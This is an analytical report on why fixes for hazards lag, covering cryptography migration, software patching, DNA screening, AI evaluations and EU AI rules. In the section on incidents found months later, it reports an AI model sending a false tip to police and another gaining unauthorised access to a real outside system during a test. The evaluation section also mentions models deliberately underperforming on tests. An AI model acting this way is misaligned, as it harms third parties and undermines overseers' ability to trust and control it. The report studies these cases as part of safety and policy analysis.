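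Soghoian also warns that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. He compares it to the work before 2000 to fix computers that stored only two digits of the year, but without the years of planning and testing that went into it. Starting with the data that must stay secret longest and leaving short-lived data for later would limit both the exposure and the disruption.

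Another danger of hurrying is choosing a replacement that turns out to be weak. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on one processor core. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA have held up better. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on the kind of mathematics behind them, but Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Browser connections commonly combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so an attacker has to break both. If 256-bit curves turn out to be broken, those connections will depend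 on ML-KEM alone.

### The retirement of SHA-1

The replacement of SHA-1 shows how long such a change can take even when the weakness is widely known. SHA-1, published in 1995, computes a short fingerprint of a file, and a digital signature usually covers the fingerprint rather than the whole file. An attacker who can make a harmless file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint can get someone to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the malicious one.

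NIST had standardised a stronger family, SHA-2, by 2002. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed that finding two files with the same SHA-1 hash would take about 2^69 steps, some 2,000 times fewer than the expected 2^80. That was still more computation than almost anyone could run, and most websites kept using SHA-1 certificates for years. Websites switched faster after Microsoft in 2013 and Google in 2014 announced that their software would stop trusting those certificates. Chrome rejected them from January 2017, and a month later researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first two files with the same SHA-1 hash.

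The web therefore took 12 years after the first serious attack to replace SHA-1, and finished just in time. Other systems took longer. In 2016 the payment company Worldpay had to ask for special permission to obtain new SHA-1 certificates, because thousands of its card terminals couldn't use the replacement. By 2020 researchers could produce a more dangerous kind of match for about $45,000. NIST's deadline for ending US government use of SHA-1 is the end of 2030, nearly 26 years after the 2005 attack.

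Delays like this have caused harm. In 2004, researchers published different files that had the same fingerprint under MD5, an older algorithm. Eight years later, investigators found that the espionage program Flame had used a weakness in MD5 to forge a Microsoft signature and disguise itself as a Windows update.

Browsers rejected SHA-1 certificates more than 14 years after SHA-1's replacement became a standard. At that pace, they would stop accepting today's certificates in about 2039. Fortunately, key agreement, which protects the traffic that attackers can store, is being replaced much faster. SHA-1 doesn't keep anything secret, so replacing it late left no archive of messages for attackers to read. The 2005 attack was also public years before anyone produced two files with the same SHA-1 hash, so owners could judge how much time they had left. Only the companies and governments that know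 the details of the weaknesses found in 2026 can judge this now.

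## What makes some lags longer than others

The replacement for today's internet cryptography was ready before anyone announced the new weaknesses, but installing it will take years. By contrast, a platform may take months to find an illegal post but can delete it in a moment. The table compares these two cases with the other six. "None" means that defenders found the hazard before any known misuse.

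| Case | Discovery lag | Development lag | Deployment lag | Slowest stage | Who controls the fix | Harm first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patching | often unknown | about 4 weeks | median 43 days, with many flaws never fully fixed | deployment | software maker, then each owner | often |
| PHP2Shell | none | 71 days | unfinished; about half of systems may never get the patch | deployment | PHP's team, then packagers and site owners | no confirmed break-in |
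| Project Glasswing (open-source flaws) | mostly none | 2 weeks for serious flaws already patched; most reports had no known patch by November | not measured | development | each project's maintainers | rarely |
| Jailbreaks of hosted models | not published | about a day at best | minutes | discovery or development | the developer | unknown |
| DNA-order screening | none | 1–2 weeks for a partial patch, 9–10 months for a tested one | unfinished; US funding rule takes full effect in October 2027 | deployment | screening-software makers and hundreds of suppliers | none known |
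| Covid-19 vaccines | not measured | 333 days from genome to first dose | over 388 days in more than 90 countries | deployment in those countries | manufacturers, regulators and governments | yes |
| Illegal posts | most of an average 6–286 days, depending on the platform | typically within a day of a complaint | almost none | discovery | the platform | yes |
| Internet cryptography | unknown | none, since the replacement was ready in August 2024 | unfinished; deadlines from 2027 to 2031 | deployment | browser makers, network companies and system owners | none known |

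Deployment is the slowest known stage in four cases, and in a fifth for the countries that waited longest for vaccines. It takes almost no time when one company can deploy a fix alone, as with jailbreaks and illegal posts.

The entries are better for comparing stages within a case than for ranking cases. The 43 days for software is a median for flaws that owners fully fixed, while the 388 days for vaccines covers only the slower countries.

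### Five explanations

Some lags may be long because many parties have to act. OpenAI can change a filter for all its users, whereas a PHP patch has to go through operating system makers to the owners of millions of servers.

The lag also depends on how the parties depend on each other. Suppose each party takes 30 days on average, with exponentially distributed waits. If 1,000 owners can all patch at once, the last finishes after about 225 days, but average exposure is still 30 days. If three suppliers have to act one after another, everyone waits 90 days on average. If everyone has to agree, as PHP's security team had to, a fix can stall indefinitely.

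X's handling of sexual deepfakes does not fit this explanation. Only one company had to act, yet it removed none of the images that researchers had reported as non-consensual nudity.

Another possibility is that lags are long when the people who pay for a fix don't suffer the harm. DNA suppliers fit this explanation well, since screening costs them money while an attack would mostly hurt other people. Few of them screen in a way that outsiders can identify. But English hospital trusts had good reason to protect their own computers from WannaCry, and the attack still disrupted about a third of them two months after the patch came out. Even an owner who would bear all of the harm may put off installing a patch, because the burden is immediate and the harm is only a possibility.

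Visible hazards might also get faster responses, as the PHP flaw did once Calif had demonstrated an attack. But in other cases visibility was neither necessary for a fast response nor enough to produce one. The makers of DNA-screening software released a partial patch within two weeks even though there were no victims, and browsers didn't reject SHA-1 certificates until 12 years after researchers published a serious attack.

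Testing was the main reason Covid-19 vaccines took as long as they did, because trials took up most of the time before authorisation. It explains much less of the lag in cryptography. Researchers spent years examining the new algorithms before NIST published its standards, but most of the delay since then has been in deployment.

Finally, a lag may be long because nobody has the authority to impose the fix. Websites dropped SHA-1 faster after Microsoft and Google announced that their software would stop accepting it. But authority does not always prevent a long lag. President Trump used his to give officials 90 days to produce a new US framework for DNA screening, and they took 549 days.

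None of the five explanations covers every case. Testing seems to explain slow development best, while the speed of deployment depends more on whether someone can act alone and has a strong reason to. X met both conditions when it received copyright complaints about images, and it removed them within about a day.

Eight cases can't establish how much each factor matters. Five yes-or-no factors have 32 possible combinations, so eight cases cover at most a quarter of them. The factors also tend to occur together, because often nobody can impose a fix that needs thousands of owners to act. Several cases overlap as well. PHP2Shell is an example of software patching, and Anthropic appears in four cases.

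Another problem is that these cases are famous or well documented, so they leave out hazards that someone fixed quietly or that nobody has noticed. Delays are also easy to explain after the fact. The X experiment is stronger evidence than the table because it changed the type of complaint while keeping the platform and kind of image the same, although the two complaint forms also asked for different information. A better test of all five explanations would randomly sample hazards when they are first reported and record what happens to each.

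### Incidents found months later

The discovery column is the weakest part of the table because it can only include hazards that someone eventually noticed. Two incidents at Anthropic suggest that even a company with complete records can take months to notice what its own models have done.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, filling in a form to indicate that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. That period includes the time Anthropic took both to notice the tip and to report it.

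The tip did little harm. It never reached the police, who later found it in the site's records, marked as spam. An ordinary spam control had apparently stopped it before the police knew that an AI model might send them false evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this group of incidents as having "minimal real-world impact". A more plausible tip might have got through, and detectives could have wasted a lot of work on a false lead in 81 days.

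In the other, more serious incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, found three such incidents. That search missed the set of records containing the January incident, which staff found only in August while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR.

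Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude, which found no further incidents as severe. Anthropic had held the evidence of the January incident for about seven months, so the delay came from not looking in the right place. Even the larger search depended on the first scan to pick out the right transcripts for Claude to review.

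### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons, to find some hazards before they harm anyone. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how late these tests may detect such abilities. In its analysis, a tester estimates how dangerous an AI model is from the most dangerous ability that any test has revealed. Because tests can miss abilities, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

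Suppose a government wants to know when models pass a certain level of danger. If tests are equally sensitive at every level above that threshold, the model gives:

chance that nobody has noticed = exp(−test sensitivity × distance past the threshold)

Bova and colleagues identify uncertainty about AI progress and competition between developers as two causes of late detection. With a sensitivity of 0.5 per doubling of ability, the chance that nobody has noticed the hazard is still 37% after two doublings. They recommend dividing money between tests close to current abilities and tests of more severe dangers. If testers have built only tests that today's models can nearly pass, a sudden improvement could take a model well past the threshold unnoticed.

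*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) also accounts for the cost of testing. Bova measures an AI system's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Bova assumes that this length doubles about every seven months from 2025 to 2030, following a trend METR measured. In the data Bova used, a test task that takes a person twice as long costs roughly twice as much to run.

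A full evaluation covers tasks ranging from those the system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. A tester who can't afford all of these drops the longest tasks first. If the budget covers a share f of the full cost, Bova's equations then reduce to:

longest task tested = f × longest task in the full evaluation + (1 − f) × shortest task

For example, a full evaluation of a system that completes 8-hour tasks half the time might use tasks of 1 to 64 hours. Half the budget for that evaluation covers tasks of up to 32.5 hours. A tenth covers tasks of up to 7.3 hours, so the tester sees almost nothing of the harder half of the range, which is 8 to 64 hours when measured in doublings.

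Budgets have to grow quickly to keep up, because the cost of a full evaluation doubles as fast as ability. A fixed budget that covers a full evaluation today would cover only a tenth of one after about 23 months. Ability has since grown faster. METR reported in November 2026 that ability on its largely software tasks was doubling every 3.6 months, which would shorten the 23 months to 12.

Bova simulated testers trying to notice when AI systems could complete tasks that take a person about two weeks. Some testers fitted a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and used it to estimate the system's ability. They noticed on time even with large budget cuts. Others added up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, which Bova considers close to current practice. They did well only with nearly the full budget. As the budget shrank, they noticed late or, increasingly often, not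 at all. This is probably because testers can extend a curve from shorter tasks, whereas a total score loses the points for every task they drop.

The comparison favours curve fitting because Bova's simulated systems succeed and fail according to exactly that kind of curve. A real system might improve suddenly on long tasks or deliberately do badly on a test. The lags also exclude the worst outcomes, the simulations in which the tester never noticed. Still, the model gives good reason to think that the way testers score results can matter as much as the amount they spend.

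### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

Lawmaking can take years even after a government has noticed a hazard and chosen a response. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Among other things, the Act sets safety duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, dates its adoption to June 2024. In July 2026, six days before the first of the high-risk duties were due to apply, an amendment postponing them came into force:

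| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Time from proposal to new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6.6 years |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7.3 years |

For stand-alone systems, slightly less than half of the 6.6 years was spent negotiating the law, and the rest is for preparing to apply it. The full lag is longer because employers were already using AI to choose staff before the Commission proposed the law.

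The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement mainly to delays in writing the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. The Commission had wanted the duties to start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for the rest. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates instead. They chose the Commission's latest dates, so the duties can't start sooner even if the standards are finished early. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same problem in 2027.

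The postponement also gives companies longer to put exempt systems on the market. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, says the ban starts on 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment came into force and a year before the first postponed duties begin. The publicity around Grok's images may be one reason for the early date. But companies could also comply with the ban without waiting for new technical standards, so the date is weak evidence that visible harm produces faster laws.

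### Waiting for better evidence

Some delay is deliberate, because a government or company wants to know more before it pays for a countermeasure. Waiting can be sensible. Attackers use only about one in 400 published software flaws, so treating every flaw as an emergency would waste most of the effort. Early action can also commit people to the wrong fix. Anyone who had adopted the post-quantum candidate SIKE early would have had to replace it after researchers broke it in 2022. The EU negotiated its AI rules for three years and still found them more burdensome than it had expected.

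Whether waiting is worthwhile depends largely on what happens to the harm in the meantime. Suppose a countermeasure costs £10 million and would end a hazard immediately. There is a 20% chance that the hazard is real, in which case it does £1 million of harm a month, and a six-month study would show whether it is real. Acting now costs £10 million. Waiting for the study has an expected cost of £3.2 million, because there is only a 20% chance of suffering £6 million of harm and then paying £10 million for the countermeasure.

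If the harm doubles every month, as it might in an epidemic, six months of harm comes to £63 million and the expected cost of waiting rises to £14.6 million. Acting now is then cheaper, even though there is an 80% chance that the money will be wasted.

The example assumes that the countermeasure works at once. If it takes seven years to deploy, as a switch to new cryptography might, a six-month study delays the whole process by six months. Waiting is also more dangerous when the harm can't be undone. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after learning that criminals are using it, and new encryption can't protect messages that someone has already copied.

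Waiting for evidence has little value unless someone is looking for it. PHP's team had known of a possible flaw since 2024, but only an outside audit established how dangerous it was, less than two weeks after the audit began. The EU's postponement is meant to give standards bodies and national authorities time to catch up, so it won't establish how dangerous high-risk AI systems are.

A decision to wait can also apply to only some stages. For example, NIST began choosing post-quantum algorithms without committing anyone to replacing their systems.

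## Ways to shorten the lag, and what they cost

Most measures shorten only one stage of a lag. Requiring incident reports may help defenders learn of a hazard sooner, but it doesn't give them a patch, and a tool that writes patches doesn't get anyone to install them. Each measure also has drawbacks, and some of the fastest ones have caused serious damage.

### Incident reporting

A company is often the first to learn of a hazard that also threatens other people. Several rules in force in 2026 limit how long it can wait before telling the authorities:

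| Rule | What companies must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | flaws in their products that attackers are using | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
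| California's SB 53, from 1 January 2026 | critical safety incidents involving frontier AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The code of practice is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it still have to report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act.

None of these time limits starts until the company knows of the problem, so they would not have shortened the seven months in which Anthropic had records of its model's January break-in but hadn't noticed it. California probably wouldn't have required a report about the false murder tip, because its definition of a reportable incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk.

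Some of the best evidence that reporting duties reduce harm comes from older laws on stolen personal data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares American states that adopted such laws in different years and estimates that the laws cut identity theft resulting from data breaches by about 6% on average. Those laws achieved this modest benefit by requiring companies to tell the victims, who could then watch their bank accounts, whereas a report to a government agency helps only if the agency acts on it.

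Reporting takes up staff time during an emergency and, more seriously, lets more people learn about unpatched flaws. In 2023, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the 24-hour reporting rule in the Cyber Resilience Act. They warned that government agencies across Europe would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the agencies themselves could exploit. The risk is real, since the NSA used EternalBlue for years before Microsoft could patch the flaw. But the rule covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so some attackers already know about a flaw by the time a company reports it.

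### Automated repair

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to test how well software can find and patch flaws without human help. For the final round, the organisers inserted flaws into copies of real open-source programs. According to the results DARPA announced in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and supplied patches for 11.

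These results are much faster than the two weeks that maintainers take to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. But the contest's organisers could check a patch by rerunning the attack and the program's tests, whereas a maintainer also has to decide whether the change will suit millions of users and every supported release. PHP's team had several possible fixes in 2024 and couldn't agree on any.

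Google DeepMind tried a similar approach on software in use. In October 2025 it reported that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed each fix before it went to the maintainers. The rate was about 12 fixes a month, far fewer than you would expect from the contest's speed.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme that later led Calif to the PHP flaw. Security engineers check the models' findings before maintainers see them, remove duplicates and write patches. More than 30 projects had joined by the time SecurityWeek covered the launch. The programme targets the right problem, because maintainers such as Stenberg spend much more time assessing reports than writing fixes. But it needs many skilled people, so it may be hard to extend to thousands of small projects.

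Automated repair helps defenders overall only if it keeps pace with automated attack. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, who thinks AI is "not quite as good" at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. The present backlog is consistent with his view, but a shortage of reviewers would produce a backlog even if the patches were perfect.

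### Disclosure deadlines

A software maker may have the staff to fix a flaw but little reason to hurry while the flaw is secret. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw became public, the chance of its maker releasing a patch on any given day rose nearly two and a half times.

Publishing every flaw immediately would still usually be a mistake. Suppose a company would take 100 days on average to patch a secret flaw, and therefore about 40 days to patch a public one. If the attack rate is 0.1% a month while the flaw is secret and 5% a month once it is public, the chance of an attack before the patch is about 0.3% with secrecy and 6.5% with publication. Publication makes such an attack about 20 times as likely, even though the patch arrives sooner.

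A deadline relies on the threat of publication alone to speed up fixes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), Google reported that makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws the team told them about in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Only one of the 2021 flaws was still unfixed after the deadline and the short extension Google allows.

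Google had no comparison group, so software makers might have become faster without a deadline. Most of them were also large companies with security teams. Most of the bugs Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch well after 90 days. Deadlines seem to work on companies that could act but haven't bothered to, but they do little for volunteers who have no time.

Rapid rediscovery also makes Project Zero's 90-day deadline look long. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product contained it and when the deadline would expire, so that other companies would be ready to pass on the fix. Chainguard has since found the PHP flaw in one night from a similarly vague tip, so the policy looks riskier than it did in 2025, at least for products that attackers weren't already searching.

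### OpenAI's five-stage plan

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws in software that many other products depend on, based on its experience with PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also use leading AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
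2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early access. For example, a firewall company can write rules to block the attack.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP this included the White House, CISA and foreign partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people install it.

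The maintainers decide who gets early access. They consider an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each organisation receives only what it needs, which may be a few signs of attack to look for or a complete working exploit.

Telling people in stages can greatly reduce the chance of a leak. If 100 companies each have a 1% chance of leaking over a 60-day embargo, telling only ten on the first day and the other 90 in the last week cuts the chance of a leak from 63% to about 19%. But the 90 then have one week to prepare instead of more than eight.

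The first stage would also have helped PHP if it had caught that the October fix was incomplete. It is cheap to check a patch with the same kind of model that attackers will use on it, and maintainers should probably do so even if they don't adopt the rest of the plan.

The plan is less helpful on the dispute between Chainguard and the PHP Foundation. Under the plan, participants should reconsider the date if the flaw leaks, a public patch reveals it or attackers exploit it. Chainguard and the Foundation already agreed that exploitation would matter, but they disagreed about whether failed attempts counted and who should decide. The plan gives maintainers the final say on access, but that doesn't settle what a company may do with a fix it already has.

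Maintainers would also have to judge which of a hundred companies to trust, on top of their other work. And the third stage gives governments advance knowledge of flaws that their intelligence agencies might want to use. OpenAI leaves several important questions open, including how long an embargo should last, how to fix old versions that no longer get updates, and whether governments or operators should be able to exploit a flaw to patch their own systems after losing administrative access.

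OpenAI expects many more flaws like PHP's in the coming months. In November, Calif used AI to help find another in the programming language Java.

### Automatic updates

The deployment lag is shortest when users don't have to do anything. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Duebendorfer and Frei compared web browsers by the share of users who had the newest version three weeks after its release. Google's Chrome, which updated itself without asking, reached 97%. Firefox, which asked first, reached 85%, while Apple's Safari reached 53% and Opera 24%. Chrome users may have cared more about new software than others did, but that could hardly explain the whole difference.

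Most browsers and phones now update themselves, and these automatic updates have moved many people to post-quantum encryption without their noticing. Automatic updates are harder to use on a hospital server, where an unexpected restart could interrupt treatment and new software might break a program written years ago for an older version.

An automatic update system also gives whoever controls it access to every machine it updates. In 2017, attackers first spread the NotPetya malware by taking over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Companies that had installed its updates promptly were infected first.

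### Federal patching deadlines

The US government has tried to speed up its own agencies with deadlines. In November 2021, CISA created its catalogue of exploited flaws and ordered civilian agencies to fix them. ITPro's *CISA gives civilian agencies two weeks to patch recent security exploits* reports that agencies had two weeks for flaws identified that year and six months for older ones. Agencies had to report their progress but, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

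SecurityWeek reports that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of these flaws by 2023. The number of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% in federal agencies, compared with 31% in local governments and critical infrastructure, which had no such deadlines. If the federal number had fallen by only 31%, it would have been about two and a half times as high.

This is fairly good evidence that the deadlines helped, even without penalties. But federal agencies may differ from local governments in other ways, such as having more money for security. The measure also starts at 45 days, so it doesn't show how many flaws the agencies fixed within the required two weeks.

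On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced the old rules with a directive that sets deadlines by risk. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists the four criteria: whether the machine is reachable from the public internet, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, whether the attack gives control of the system, and whether anyone is already using it. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

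A three-day deadline would have passed before groups attacked BeyondTrust's software, which they did within four days of disclosure. CISA tries to make such a deadline manageable by letting agencies postpone less urgent work. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws needed fixing in three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

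Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines, so nobody has measured compliance yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules.

### Fixes that cause outages

Even carefully written patches sometimes fail. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined fixes for more than 3,000 flaws in open-source software. About 7% of the fixes didn't fully remove the flaw, and nearly 5% damaged the software in some other way. If a bank installed such patches, its customers usually wouldn't notice the damage.

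The most damaging failure so far came from the security company CrowdStrike. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers' Windows machines an update meant to detect a new kind of attack. The update supplied 21 pieces of data to a program that expected 20, and the program crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the update had already disabled about 8.5 million machines, many of which had to be repaired by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

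CrowdStrike's update is strong evidence of the harm that haste can cause, because it was a countermeasure that the company sent to everyone quickly to keep up with fast-changing attacks. It was not a patch, since it didn't remove a flaw from any program.

The outages of November 2026 are much weaker evidence. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected the stated causes of nine that happened within six days:

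| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Link to security patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | hidden defect in its servers | not established |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | probably a new router | none known |
| 13 November | Workday | backup system wrote to live databases | none known |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | unspecified software bug | suggested, without details |
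| 17 November | NSA | PHP patches | stated by the director of national intelligence |
| 17 November | Apple | faulty internal update | purpose of update unknown |
| 13–17 November | Anthropic, United Airlines, Marriott | no detailed cause published | none known |

The NSA's case is the clearest. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems failed to restart properly after staff patched them for the PHP flaws. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who agreed. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the trouble lasted three days.

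It is less clear that the NSA was hasty. The outage began 27 days after the first PHP patches came out. It also hit an internal network for classified information, which strangers on the internet presumably couldn't reach, so the agency may have had time for more testing.

Microsoft's outage, the largest of the nine, involved an update but perhaps not a security fix. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces it to a defect dormant since the summer. According to Microsoft (2026), the defect overwhelmed its servers only when planned maintenance, redirected traffic and North America's busiest hours coincided. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that the company hasn't explained what the summer update was for.

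Public explanations of the bank outages give few details. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan blamed security patching in response to AI. A congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) said organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". Both may know things they can't publish, but a bank also has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to ordinary carelessness. Tangermann's headline goes too far, since no bank has publicly tied a particular outage to a particular patch.

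The timing may be mostly coincidence. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about services that have stopped working, counted four large outages that week, compared with slightly more than one in a normal week. If large outages came at random at a rate of 1.1 a week, a week with at least four would occur about once a year. Downdetector's figures also show outages becoming less common since about 2022, although they can't show what caused any of them. Patching has clearly caused at least one recent outage, but there is little sign yet that the surge in patches has made outages more frequent overall.

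### Staged rollout

The usual compromise between speed and safety is to update a few machines first and check that they still work before updating the rest. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of its main program but not for detection updates. Even a one-hour first stage would probably have revealed the fault, because the machines crashed almost immediately. The company has since begun releasing detection updates in stages too.

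Updating machines in stages leaves the later ones exposed for longer. If a company with 10,000 machines updates 100 immediately, 900 after a day and the remaining 9,000 after two days, it adds 18,900 machine-days of exposure compared with updating them all at once. If one update in 1,000 crashes every machine that receives it, stopping after the first 100 machines prevents 9,900 crashes when an update is faulty, or about 10 per update averaged over all updates.

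The two-day schedule is worthwhile if the attack rate is low enough. At 0.1% a month for each machine, it leads to about 0.6 more break-ins, which is reasonable for avoiding ten crashes. At 5% a month it leads to about 32 more, and a break-in usually does far more harm than a crash. At that rate, the company should shorten the stages to a few hours, or block the attack with a firewall rule while it tests the patch.

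Staging works only on faults that appear soon and often. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, the first 100 machines have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for months, so a rollout over several days would not have caught it.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

A flaw that never gets into a program has no lag, and some programming languages prevent common mistakes that cause flaws. Many serious flaws come from a program reading or writing the wrong part of a computer's memory, which languages such as C permit and languages such as Rust mostly prevent. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that such flaws fell from 76% of Android's total in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after Google began writing most new code in safer languages. Google did not rewrite most of the old code, where the number of remaining flaws declines as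 people find and fix them.

*Formal verification* can give a stronger guarantee than testing, which tries only some of a program's possible inputs. A formal proof shows that the program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step. The difficulty has always been the amount of work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

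AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs that would have made the property false.

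The guarantees are narrower than one might expect from the number of libraries. For one library used with RISC-V chips, Claude proved that test programs built from it that run one task at a time can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't rule out a crash with a longer input or when several tasks run at once. A proof also covers only the property someone specified. A program that never misuses memory can still send a patient's file to the wrong doctor, and a verified encryption library wouldn't keep data secure if the mathematics behind the encryption turned out to be weak.

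Developers also have to keep proofs up to date as their programs change. If AI can do this cheaply, verification may eventually protect heavily used libraries better than faster patching. But 123 libraries are a tiny share of the software in use, and owners still have to install the verified versions.

### Slowing the arrival of hazards

Defenders could also get more time if new capabilities arrived more slowly. Restricting who can use a new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, delays its misuse but doesn't stop the developer from using it to build an even stronger one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addresses that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by proposing a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. He opposes a general pause, but his plan would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place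 evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous training.

The argument for a wait is strongest if AI speeds up its own development but not the people who have to respond. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model, and each model reveals 120 serious flaws in widely used software. If the maintainers can fix 15 flaws a month, they fix 90 before the next model arrives, so their backlog grows. A 75-day wait before the next model gives them 255 days, enough to fix all 120. But if the next model would double the maintainers' speed, the wait also postpones that help.

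Support for slowing down is unusually broad within the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

Critics suspect the companies' motives. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The objection has some force, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. But a rule that applied only to the most capable models would also slow Anthropic, and would mostly leave small companies alone.

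Competition from abroad is a more serious problem. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, is about three months behind the best public closed models. If American companies waited 60 to 90 days and Chinese companies didn't, one wait could use up most of that lead. Defenders would then get little extra time, and the next dangerous capability might appear first in a downloadable model, which nobody can recall. A wait therefore needs either an agreement with China or a larger lead.

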